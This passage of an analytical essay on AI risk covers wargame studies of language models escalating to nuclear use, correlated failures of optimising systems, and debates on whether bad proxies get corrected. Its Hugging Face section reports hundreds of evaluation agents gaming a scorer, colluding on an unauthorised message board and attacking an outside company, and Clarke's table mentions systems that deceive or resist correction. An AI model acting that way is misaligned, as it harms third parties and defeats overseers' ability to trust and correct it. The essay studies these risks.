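Experiments with language models test a different stage, the advice on what to do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The simulations started from one of three scenarios, which were neutral, an invasion or a cyberattack. No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks in any scenario, and military capacity rose throughout. The models were GPT-4 and others of its time or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

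Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a 30-step ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight concessions. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

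A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a game. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country being advised and asked every question five times. Half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening force or using it, with either conventional or nuclear weapons.

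| Study | Models | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat | Nuclear attack in 0 to 0.21% of actions |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4-Base, without safety training | Nuclear attack in about 7% of actions |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of 21 games; one deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war |
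| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of escalation answers; use in under 2% |

Payne's 95% figure is a share of games, whereas the "under 2%" below it, from Jensen and colleagues, is a share of answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices on average. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, would do so at least once in about 45% of games that long, if each choice were independent. The difference in what was counted therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the design of Payne's game probably explains much of the rest.

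In Payne's game, the player who took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one of the players had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. Some prompts also encouraged escalation, and one included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." The simulation also replaced some nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones to represent accidents, which caused both of the all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2.

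Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all eight with one. But the scenarios with deadlines also included the most alarming prompts, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

Jensen and colleagues found less extreme behaviour and more inconsistency. The five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

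Wording can even determine whether a model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of these models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A ministry could not assume that a model that showed restraint in one test would also do so with the ministry's own prompts.

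### Whether a wrong objective explains the escalation

Payne's tournament looks like a proxy failure built in by the experimenter, because territory decided the winner and the victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. We should expect similar failures if a defence ministry gave a planning tool a similar score. But the models did not simply maximise territory. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, largely because it kept holding back, and Claude never chose all-out war.

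Models also escalated conflicts in a simulation by Rivera and colleagues, who calculated an escalation score for each nation but never showed it to the models. They suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, but say this possible bias in the training text still needs testing. The simulated nations also had conflicting goals, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without such goals.

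In their tests, the base version of GPT-4, which had only learned to predict text, chose a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions. The version that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings never did. Human ratings are themselves a proxy for good behaviour, but in this case optimising for them seems to have made the model much safer. Payne suspects that this kind of training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint, though he cannot confirm it from outside the company.

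In other cases the problem may be instability. In the benchmark, 78% of the nuclear answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek were to questions that it also gave non-nuclear answers to. A model with a fixed but mistaken goal would be more consistent. The wargames therefore give good reason to distrust language models as crisis advisers, but only weak evidence that proxy failure is the cause. To test whether it is, researchers could keep the model and scenario the same, add limiting civilian deaths to the stated objective, and see whether escalation falls.

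All of these studies differ greatly from real command. None of them gave a model's advice to a leader who had other advisers and could phone other people. The benchmark's fixed options left out private messages, consultation with allies and requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

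### How better software could prevent a war

Supporters of decision support can use the same warning example. Suppose better analysis cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% while detecting just as many attacks. There would be about one false alarm a decade instead of ten a year, and real attacks would cause about 9% of alarms instead of 0.1%. Such a system could have prevented the false alarm that Petrov had to assess.

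Some of the gain could disappear if officers came to trust alarms more. Officers who see ten false alarms a year learn to doubt them, but if there were only one a decade, they might take it very seriously. If they became 100 times as likely to endorse a false alarm, mistaken reports of an attack would be as common as before. That would be a large change, though, and training could prevent it. Better detection is probably beneficial as long as commanders know that most alarms would still be false.

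Software could also help after an alarm. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* accepts that AI is in principle well suited to combining data from many sources and evaluating courses of action. If AI did in one minute what takes a staff ten minutes, a leader would have nine more minutes to think or call the other side. It might also identify an innocent explanation that frightened people had missed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes the hope that models can generate ideas without human bias or emotion. But it adds that leaders in a crisis often need to imagine the opponent's position or slow events down until tempers cool.

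The benefit depends on what governments do with the time they save. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US arms control officials, covers whether decision support reduces nuclear risk or just makes escalation faster and more opaque. A government that fears its opponent will act quickly has an incentive to shorten its own deliberations, and the opponent's automated systems might then react to its moves. The designers' objective also matters. A tool might suggest waiting if it is scored on how well it describes the uncertainty, but scoring it on how quickly it delivers a recommendation does not reward that advice.

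Military decision-support systems could therefore make nuclear war either more or less likely. A missile-warning system with an imperfect objective could still lower the risk, like the flood-warning program with a flawed score.

### What governments have promised

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the seven as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made a joint statement in 2022, and the United States and China made one in November 2024. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that such decisions "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use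 Pledges* (2026).

Attempts to go further have made less progress. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source, reports that the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems in December 2025, but that no nuclear-armed state supported the call. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* describes a joint commitment to talks on reducing nuclear risk, with no timetable, and mentions no pledge on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that analysts expected little change in the three countries' big disputes, including those over AI.

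At a meeting two weeks later, the countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in early-warning and communication systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

That warning addresses what most of the promises leave out, since they concern only the final decision. A government could keep its promise while software raised the alarm, assessed the enemy's intentions and drew up possible responses. The president would still make the choice, but possibly based on false information. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders who come to depend on such advice may follow it with little thought, which would effectively leave the software in charge. Other countries would also struggle to check any promise about software, because satellites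 can't photograph it as they can a missile silo.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a different standard, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, then assess whether the whole system, including its AI, stayed below it. This would cover errors in warning and analysis that the existing promises ignore. The standard would be hard to apply because nobody can test directly for an event that should almost never happen. Assessors would have to rely on models of how people and machines fail. The limit would also be an imperfect proxy for safety, because assessors might not count a launch as an accident if a leader deliberately started a war after reading a mistaken analysis.

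## Can many optimising systems fail together and enlarge a shock?

An assessor could test a missile-warning program thoroughly and still miss how a rival's program will react to it. Trading programs, hospital schedulers and coding agents also work among other systems that optimise their own measures. Even if each system has a tolerable proxy, a group of them can do damage that none could do alone. They may react to one another in a loop, fail all at once because they share a flaw, or each use up a little of the spare capacity that everybody needs in an emergency.

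### Systems that react to one another

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the study of Goodhart effects from single systems to groups. What Manheim calls "accidental steering" happens when several systems change their surroundings in ways that at least one system's model leaves out. Together they can push conditions into a range where their measures no longer track their goals. "Coordination failure" happens when systems with compatible goals clash. For example, research groups that would all benefit from each other's discoveries may spend so much effort competing for grants that less science gets done.

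One of his models of accidental steering contains a hidden threshold. Each system raises a quantity of its own, and X is the total. Everyone gains as X rises, until it passes a threshold T and the gain becomes a loss:

value = a + X, if X is at most T

value = a − X, if X is above T

Manheim compares failures among many optimising systems to overfishing. Suppose five fleets fish separate regions, and the whole stock collapses if their total catch exceeds 100 tonnes a week. At 19 tonnes each, they catch 95 and all do well. If each fleet's software then raises its catch to 21 tonnes, the total reaches 105 and the stock collapses. One fleet catching 21 tonnes would not have caused the collapse if the others had stayed at 19. Each fleet could see only its own catch, so a safety test of one fleet's software would have found nothing wrong.

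Systems can also drive each other's outputs upwards without any threshold. Two sellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, while the other set its price at 0.998 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. The actual price reached tens of millions of dollars. The episode did little harm, and a maximum price in either program would have prevented it.

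Manheim described the failures seen by 2019 as "minimally disruptive" and did not expect catastrophes from the fairly rudimentary systems then in use. But he expected the problem to worsen as systems became more complex and numerous. He also warned that making each system optimise less hard helps with a single system but is not an effective defence against failures caused by interactions between systems. For example, five fishing fleets can each take a modest catch and still overfish together.

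### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can react to one another within seconds. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices were already falling, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US futures regulator, share indices that were already more than 4% below the previous day's close fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly.

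The investor had left the selling to a program. According to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program set its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and ignored price and time. In effect, it used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb. On most days that is sensible, because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy.

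That afternoon many investors were holding back. Some of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely keep anything for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, roughly 4% of the order, and then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. High-frequency traders resold contracts to one another, which added to the trading volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling more.

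A simplified calculation shows how this can get out of hand. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute. Let m be the number of trades each one leads to as traders pass it on, counting the original sale. If everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute, then:

next minute's s = 0.09 × (20,000 + m × s)

| Trades per contract sold (m) | Where the program's sales settle |
|---|---|
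| 1 | About 2,000 a minute |
| 6 | About 3,900 a minute |
| 10 | 18,000 a minute |
| 12 | They keep growing until the order is complete |

The figures are invented, and the real market was more complicated. But demand from lasting buyers is the same in every row, so a rule that looks cautious can sell far more than those buyers want simply because traders are passing the same contracts around. The regulators concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales, especially when prices are volatile.

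The fall spread because some traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares to profit from the difference in price. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day lost 5, 10 or even 15% before recovering most or all of the loss, and a few briefly traded for a cent.

The crash stayed contained for several reasons. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled trades at the most extreme prices. More fundamentally, the companies had the same factories and customers at 2.45 as at 2.30, so anyone who noticed the low prices had a good reason to buy. Losses of food, electricity or medical care are harder to reverse, because a missed operation, for example, can't be undone the way a trade can.

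People still dispute the cause of the crash. CNNMoney (2010) noted that the official report did not name the seller, though the press had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much he contributed remains in dispute. If he did help to cause the crash, it was partly the result of one trader deceiving other people's programs, which Manheim and Garrabrant called adversarial Goodhart. Neither the sale nor Sarao's orders would explain the size of the fall without the rapid reactions of other traders.

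### Shared models, objectives and data

Systems can fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, an objective or data. This is called a correlated failure, and it can happen even if the systems don't react to one another.

Imagine ten hospital groups that use software to plan their staffing. In any winter, each group's software has a 1% chance of failing badly. If it fails at up to three groups, the others can take their patients, but four or more failures would overwhelm the region. If the groups use ten unrelated programs, the chance of four or more failures in the same winter is about one in 500,000. If they all use the same program and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is one in 100.

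Both regions average one failure every ten winters, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference between them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that links between failures do not by themselves change the expected total loss, but can change the chance of several severe losses at once.

Sharing a program also has advantages. A widely used program may get more testing, and engineers who find a fault can repair every copy. If the shared program failed only a tenth as often, patients would suffer 90% fewer failures in ordinary winters, but the chance of overwhelming the region would still be one in 1,000, or 500 times as high as with unrelated programs. The better choice depends on how much worse an overwhelming failure would be than the smaller ones.

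Buying systems from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail independently. The American hospital software that predicted medical costs instead of health needs was typical of its industry, so a hospital that switched to a rival product might well have kept the same bias. Shared data can have the same effect, because programs trained on the same quiet decades will all lack examples of the same disaster.

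The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also warned that firms using similar models might buy or sell together in a crisis and make it worse. Neither warning included a measurement of how closely firms' models agree.

A shared flaw also needs a different remedy from a chain reaction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the two and note that simultaneous failures do not show that one caused another. Cutting the links between hospitals could stop a failure from spreading, but it would not fix a fault they all already have. In the example above, it would make things worse, because the links let hospitals take each other's patients.

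### The Hugging Face incident

In a case from July 2026, AI agents shared an objective and communicated with each other. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, an automatically scored test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

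*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the main outside account. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, a contractor from the research group Redwood, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as METR's report, reports that this was also the motive the agents gave most often in their written reasoning. Many of them were trying to get the scorer to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

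This was a proxy failure because OpenAI wanted to learn how well the agents could hack and used the score as a measure of that ability. The agents pursued the score itself and harmed a company that had no part in the test. They also count as narrow optimisation systems if each agent's task was limited to raising its score.

The number of agents involved is the best evidence of correlation. If each agent had joined independently with a 1% chance, about 12 would have taken part. It is less clear why so many did. They may have acted alike because they had similar tasks and the same kind of score, and because most of the activity came from a single internal model. They may also have influenced each other, since they read each other's messages and more than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which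 suggests that the behaviour was not peculiar to one model.

The incident shows that hundreds of systems pursuing a score can together affect the world outside their test. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, because the test selected for hacking and gave the agents a reason to practise it, whereas most narrow systems have neither the skill nor the access. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of the safeguards, so we cannot tell from their report how much worse the attack might have become.

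### How efficiency uses up spare capacity

A group of systems can leave people exposed to a shock even if none of them malfunctions. If each operator's software scores better by cutting idle resources, the systems can together remove a reserve that none of the operators was responsible for maintaining.

Suppose ten hospitals have ten spare beds each. In most years, only one hospital at a time has a surge of patients, it never needs more than 40 extra beds, and its neighbours take the overflow. Each hospital uses planning software scored on the share of the hospital's beds in use. The records contain no epidemic, so the software at each hospital recommends cutting spare beds from ten to four.

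| | Spare beds in the region | Turned away in a local surge (40 extra patients) | Turned away in an epidemic (8 extra patients at every hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One hospital cuts | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten cut | 40 | 0 | 40 |

One hospital can safely cut its spare beds because the others still have some. Even after all ten have made cuts, the region handles a local surge as well as before. The loss shows only when an event strikes every hospital at once. This is the same kind of hidden threshold as in Manheim's fish example.

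Each hospital keeps the full savings from its own cuts but shares the risk with nine others, so a longer record at each hospital would not solve the problem. Even a manager who knew about epidemics would be tempted to rely on neighbouring hospitals. Someone with authority over the region has to set a minimum or pay hospitals to keep beds empty.

Software could make ordinary cost-cutting faster and more uniform if many operators adopt the same measure and use software to pursue it more thoroughly than a manager would. It could also improve resilience, because a program with data from the whole region can direct patients and supplies to where they are needed, so the same number of spare beds can serve more patients. Whether software has reduced or increased total resilience so far is an empirical question that this example can't settle.

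### How separate harms might combine

Two recent papers argue that many moderate harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the familiar scenario of a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society's resilience, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

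She illustrates it with a story set in 2035. Forged media and surveillance have destroyed trust, automated trading has made markets unstable, and insecure household devices have given attackers a way into important networks. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, false stories obstruct the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Much of this harm comes from people deliberately misusing AI. The trading programs are closer to proxy failure, and she cites flash crashes as an example of what they can do.

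Kasirzadeh's diagram marks a threshold of catastrophe, but she does not give it a value. She says that setting one would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and regular monitoring, and leaves the task to other work. This is a serious gap, because without a measure of resilience nobody can say whether society is close to the threshold or moving towards it. She proposes computer simulations as the next step. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the sudden one, but this reflects how little anyone knows and does not estimate the likelihood of either.

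*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, interactions between them will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The ten hospitals illustrate the second claim. With 100 spare beds, the region could handle an emergency that needed 60. If two such emergencies struck together, it would have to turn 20 people away. Bales argues that society's general ability to respond works in much the same way. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated crises can exhaust institutions. Wealthy people who can avoid the damage have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. He points to COVID-19, which at its peaks left little spare capacity in Britain's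 health systems.

Bales uses the definition of existential catastrophe as his threshold, so his paper doesn't identify an earlier warning level either. He considers three routes to such a catastrophe: an extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human influence, and a takeover by AI. He mentions the possibility closest to amplification only in a footnote, where he notes that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war.

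Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits to examine the cases that go badly. He also accepts that harms can offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents others. His argument is therefore a good reason to look for interactions, but it doesn't show whether their overall effect is harmful.

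### From disruption to permanent collapse

Sienicki and Sienicki examine how a local failure might grow. It first has to spread through services that depend on one another, as when a power cut disables communications. Feedback can then prolong it, because engineers who can't communicate take longer to restore the power. If the disruption also prevents governments and companies from organising a response, they may have enough equipment to recover but be unable to get it where people need it. Backups help only if they still work during the disruption, and three emergency systems that all use one telephone network will stop working together if that network fails.

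The sequence can also stop at any of these steps. Operators can isolate a damaged part of the grid, suppliers can find other routes, and local groups can manage without central instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models in which failures cascade through linked networks, but point out that applying them to real infrastructure requires evidence about how that infrastructure is connected and protected. They give no probability for the whole sequence.

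Most shocks stop, and the flash crash was a small one. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but the continent's population and economy later recovered. The two world wars destroyed cities that are now rich. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses have not been permanent and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global.

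That reply explains how a shock could spread, but barely addresses whether the damage would be permanent. COVID-19 reached almost every country and disrupted trade around the world, yet economies recovered. Connections between countries can also help them cope with a shock, since a country whose harvest fails can import food. Supporters of the accumulative hypothesis need to explain why every attempt to repair the damage would fail.

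Civilisation's survival so far doesn't rule out a permanent collapse in future. If historians listed 300 severe shocks and none had caused such a collapse, the chance of collapse per shock could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would apply to future shocks only if they resembled past ones. The record also looks more reassuring than it should, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

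Correlated failure is a more specific reason to doubt that the future will resemble the past. When earlier societies collapsed, people elsewhere usually carried on, and could later trade with the survivors or resettle the land. If hospitals, power grids and food suppliers on every continent depended on systems with the same flaw, they could all fail during the same pandemic, leaving few unaffected places to send help. To be an existential catastrophe, the damage would still have to last. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failing to recover by a certain date would not prove that recovery had become impossible. People could replace the faulty software or go back to manual methods if enough of them survived and still knew how.

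## Would the failures be noticed and corrected in time?

Probably the best objection to the case for amplification is that people notice and repair much faulty software before it can make a disaster worse. If people can see that a proxy is doing harm and can change it, the harm is temporary, and temporary harm doesn't destroy humanity's long-term potential. The health-cost software fits this objection, since researchers retrained it once they had found its bias.

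A failure can be corrected only if there is a sign that something is wrong, someone who benefits from acting on it, the power to act, and enough time. For example, a council may know that its flood-warning program misses some villages, want to help them, and have years to do it. But if only the supplier can change the program, the villages stay at risk until the supplier agrees to fix it.

People usually notice everyday failures easily. Drivers whose app sends them down a closed road complain the same day. But nobody complains about missing reserves in a quiet year, so the first clear sign that they are missing may be an epidemic. Engineers' good record with ordinary faults is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how they would handle faults that only matter in a disaster.

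### Christiano's account of how repairs stop working

The best-known argument that people would eventually fail to correct bad proxies comes from *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep whichever works. Helping him decide is harder because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens this gap because it can test a huge number of strategies against any score that is quickly available.

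Organisations pursue proxies, which gradually diverge from their real goals. A police force that aims to reduce complaints, for instance, may end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

Christiano accepts that for a while people will recognise such problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. He expects this to stop working as society grows more complex. The fixes become too hard for people to work out by reasoning, so they have to be found by trial and error, which again optimises for something easy to measure. Later, reformers meet opposition from millions of systems that all do better if nothing changes. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never reach a consensus that things have gone off course.

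The post says little about why this state would be permanent. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) proposes five mechanisms that could lock it in.

| Mechanism | How it keeps a bad proxy in use | Clarke's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the system alone loses ground to rivals | Police departments keep biased prediction software because it costs less than extra staff |
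| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system lobby against restrictions | Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so critics have little to point to | The long dispute over whether capitalism does more good than harm |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society can't function without the system, and people forget how to do the work | Giving up electricity, even if research showed that it harmed the long-term future |
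| Opposition | The systems deceive people or resist changes that would lower their scores | Recommendation algorithms that, on one account, make users' views more extreme |

Competition, lobbying and disagreement mostly delay a repair. Clarke relies on dependency and opposition to explain why the delay might never end.

Clarke finds precedents for all five. Farming arguably made most people's lives worse for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they had too many people to feed, and probably too few hunting skills, to return to foraging. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Collectively, the tribes lost control of the country. Clarke calls this evidence "far from decisive". He chose cases where lock-in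 or irreversible damage happened, and suggests that future work should look for cases where it did not.

His mechanisms are also weaker for narrow systems. Clarke expects much less opposition from software with a limited task. If a police program minimises complaints by the end of each day, a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless wouldn't help it meet that target, though the program might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Dependency explains why people would keep using a system, but not why they would keep its bad objective. Banning social media would be extremely difficult, but changing how a feed ranks posts is much easier because everyone keeps the service.

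### Ngo's doubts and Christiano's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, challenged Christiano's argument in an online exchange in 2021. He started from the ordinary expectation that a new technology's benefits usually outweigh its harms and that people tend to stop using it in ways that are bad for them. He argued that a slow catastrophe of unprecedented size should create unprecedented support for stopping it, and asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace the misaligned systems with better ones.

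Christiano answered that change might come faster than efforts to fix things. He thought it quite plausible that people would start investing heavily in the problem only five to ten years before AI made growth explosive, and that those who then tried to replace the systems would fail. He acknowledged that his story would sound very different to someone who did not expect such an acceleration.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about whether organisations with easily measured goals outcompete others. Ngo argued that a firm chasing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one chasing sustainable growth, and that the biggest technology companies have enough cash to avoid desperate trade-offs. Christiano replied that long-run profit and survival are easy to measure too, and that clear measures help an organisation act consistently. Ngo has a good point about proxies that soon hurt the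 firm using them, but competition can reward a proxy such as the share of hospital beds in use as long as there is no epidemic.

Much of the exchange concerned the difference between two kinds of measurement. Developers train a system on feedback that is easy enough to collect many thousands of times, but they can judge a deployed system by evidence that takes far more effort to gather. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained on their findings would have had little opportunity to learn how to fool those researchers. Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of measurement to be smaller, because developers will look for training methods that produce systems that do well in the more demanding evaluations, and so will select for passing those too.

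Ngo's point is stronger for narrow systems, since software that only ranks posts can't plan to mislead a later study. Christiano's point still applies if a company keeps adjusting its software until the study's results improve. So an independent check is most useful while nobody is optimising for its results.

Christiano also told Ngo that he had not intended the argument to cover narrow, non-agentic systems, and Ngo removed his discussion of it from one copy of his essay. Christiano had in mind systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Ngo thought that Facebook's news feed steers the future, in a weak sense, towards polarisation. Christiano compared this to a toaster steering the world towards more toast. A feed optimised for clicks may polarise people, but it doesn't select posts in order to polarise them, so improving it at its task needn't make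 it better at polarising.

The most alarming part of the argument, that the software would resist correction, does not apply to narrow systems. Human obstacles can still delay a repair, but they do not make it impossible. Companies compete and lobby, voters can't tell whether a system is helping, and staff forget how to work without it. Similar obstacles have delayed action on fossil fuels for decades.

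### YouTube's objective and China's grain reports

YouTube is a modest example of the kind Clarke wanted people to look for. Its early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company began to favour viewing time instead and, by its own account, accepted an immediate fall in views of about 20%. But people can spend an hour watching something and regret it. The company later asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them.

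China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is a much worse case. The government based decisions on harvest figures that its own officials distorted, though no software was involved. During the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years, the Communist Party judged local officials largely by the harvests they reported, and they competed to report more. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but statistics it published later put the figure at about 200 million.

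The state used the inflated reports to decide how much grain to take from the villages. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, yet the state took about 67 million, or roughly 40% of the crop, up from about 25% two years earlier. It returned part of this to the countryside but also exported about four million tonnes. Most estimates of deaths over the whole famine lie between 15 million and 45 million.

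It was dangerous to report bad news. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and launched a purge of supposed rightists, just before the autumn procurement. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, officials intercepted letters and prevented starving people from leaving.

The false reports were only one cause of the famine, so better statistics alone might not have prevented it. The campaign had moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction. Collective farming weakened the incentive to grow food, communal kitchens wasted it, and bad weather damaged some harvests. Historians disagree about how much each contributed. Procurement plans also adjusted slowly when output fell, which could have caused shortages even with honest figures. The leadership also had some warning, because Mao had complained about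 exaggerated targets in the spring of 1959.

| Requirement | YouTube's click objective | China's grain procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The company could see viewers abandoning videos | The officials under assessment wrote the reports and silenced people who contradicted them |
| Someone who benefits | The company, which wanted viewers to return | Hungry villagers, while officials gained by meeting targets |
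| Power to act | The company controlled its own software | The central leadership, which had just punished a critic |
| Time | Years, at little cost | Months, before people starved |

The biggest difference was that YouTube stood to lose business if it ignored disappointed viewers, while Chinese villagers could not leave, vote or publish what was happening. The source of the data also mattered, because viewers had no reason to falsify it, since they weren't promoted for watching a video to the end.

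Even in open societies, people can misreport figures that decide their own careers. Clarke gives the example of CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and which affects officers' promotion. At one point reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually caught the misreporting, but Clarke worries that similar tampering by machine-learning systems would be harder to catch, because outsiders can't easily see how they work. In a comment on his post, Rohin Shah replied that such systems are far easier to interpret than the people they would replace, though perhaps not easier than a whole institution.

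YouTube's record is also only partly reassuring. Moving away from optimising for clicks served the company's long-term interests, so it took little outside pressure. YouTube had less reason to act against conspiracy videos that kept people watching, and announced only in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer of them. Most of the failures that could weaken a response to disaster resemble the conspiracy video case, because the people harmed would not be the customers whose departure would hurt the company.

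### Whether dependence removes the means of correction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove the pressures that make powerful institutions respond to people. Some of those pressures are deliberate, such as voting and boycotts. Others exist only because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who may refuse to cooperate, and companies need workers and customers. The paper points to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might also become less responsive.

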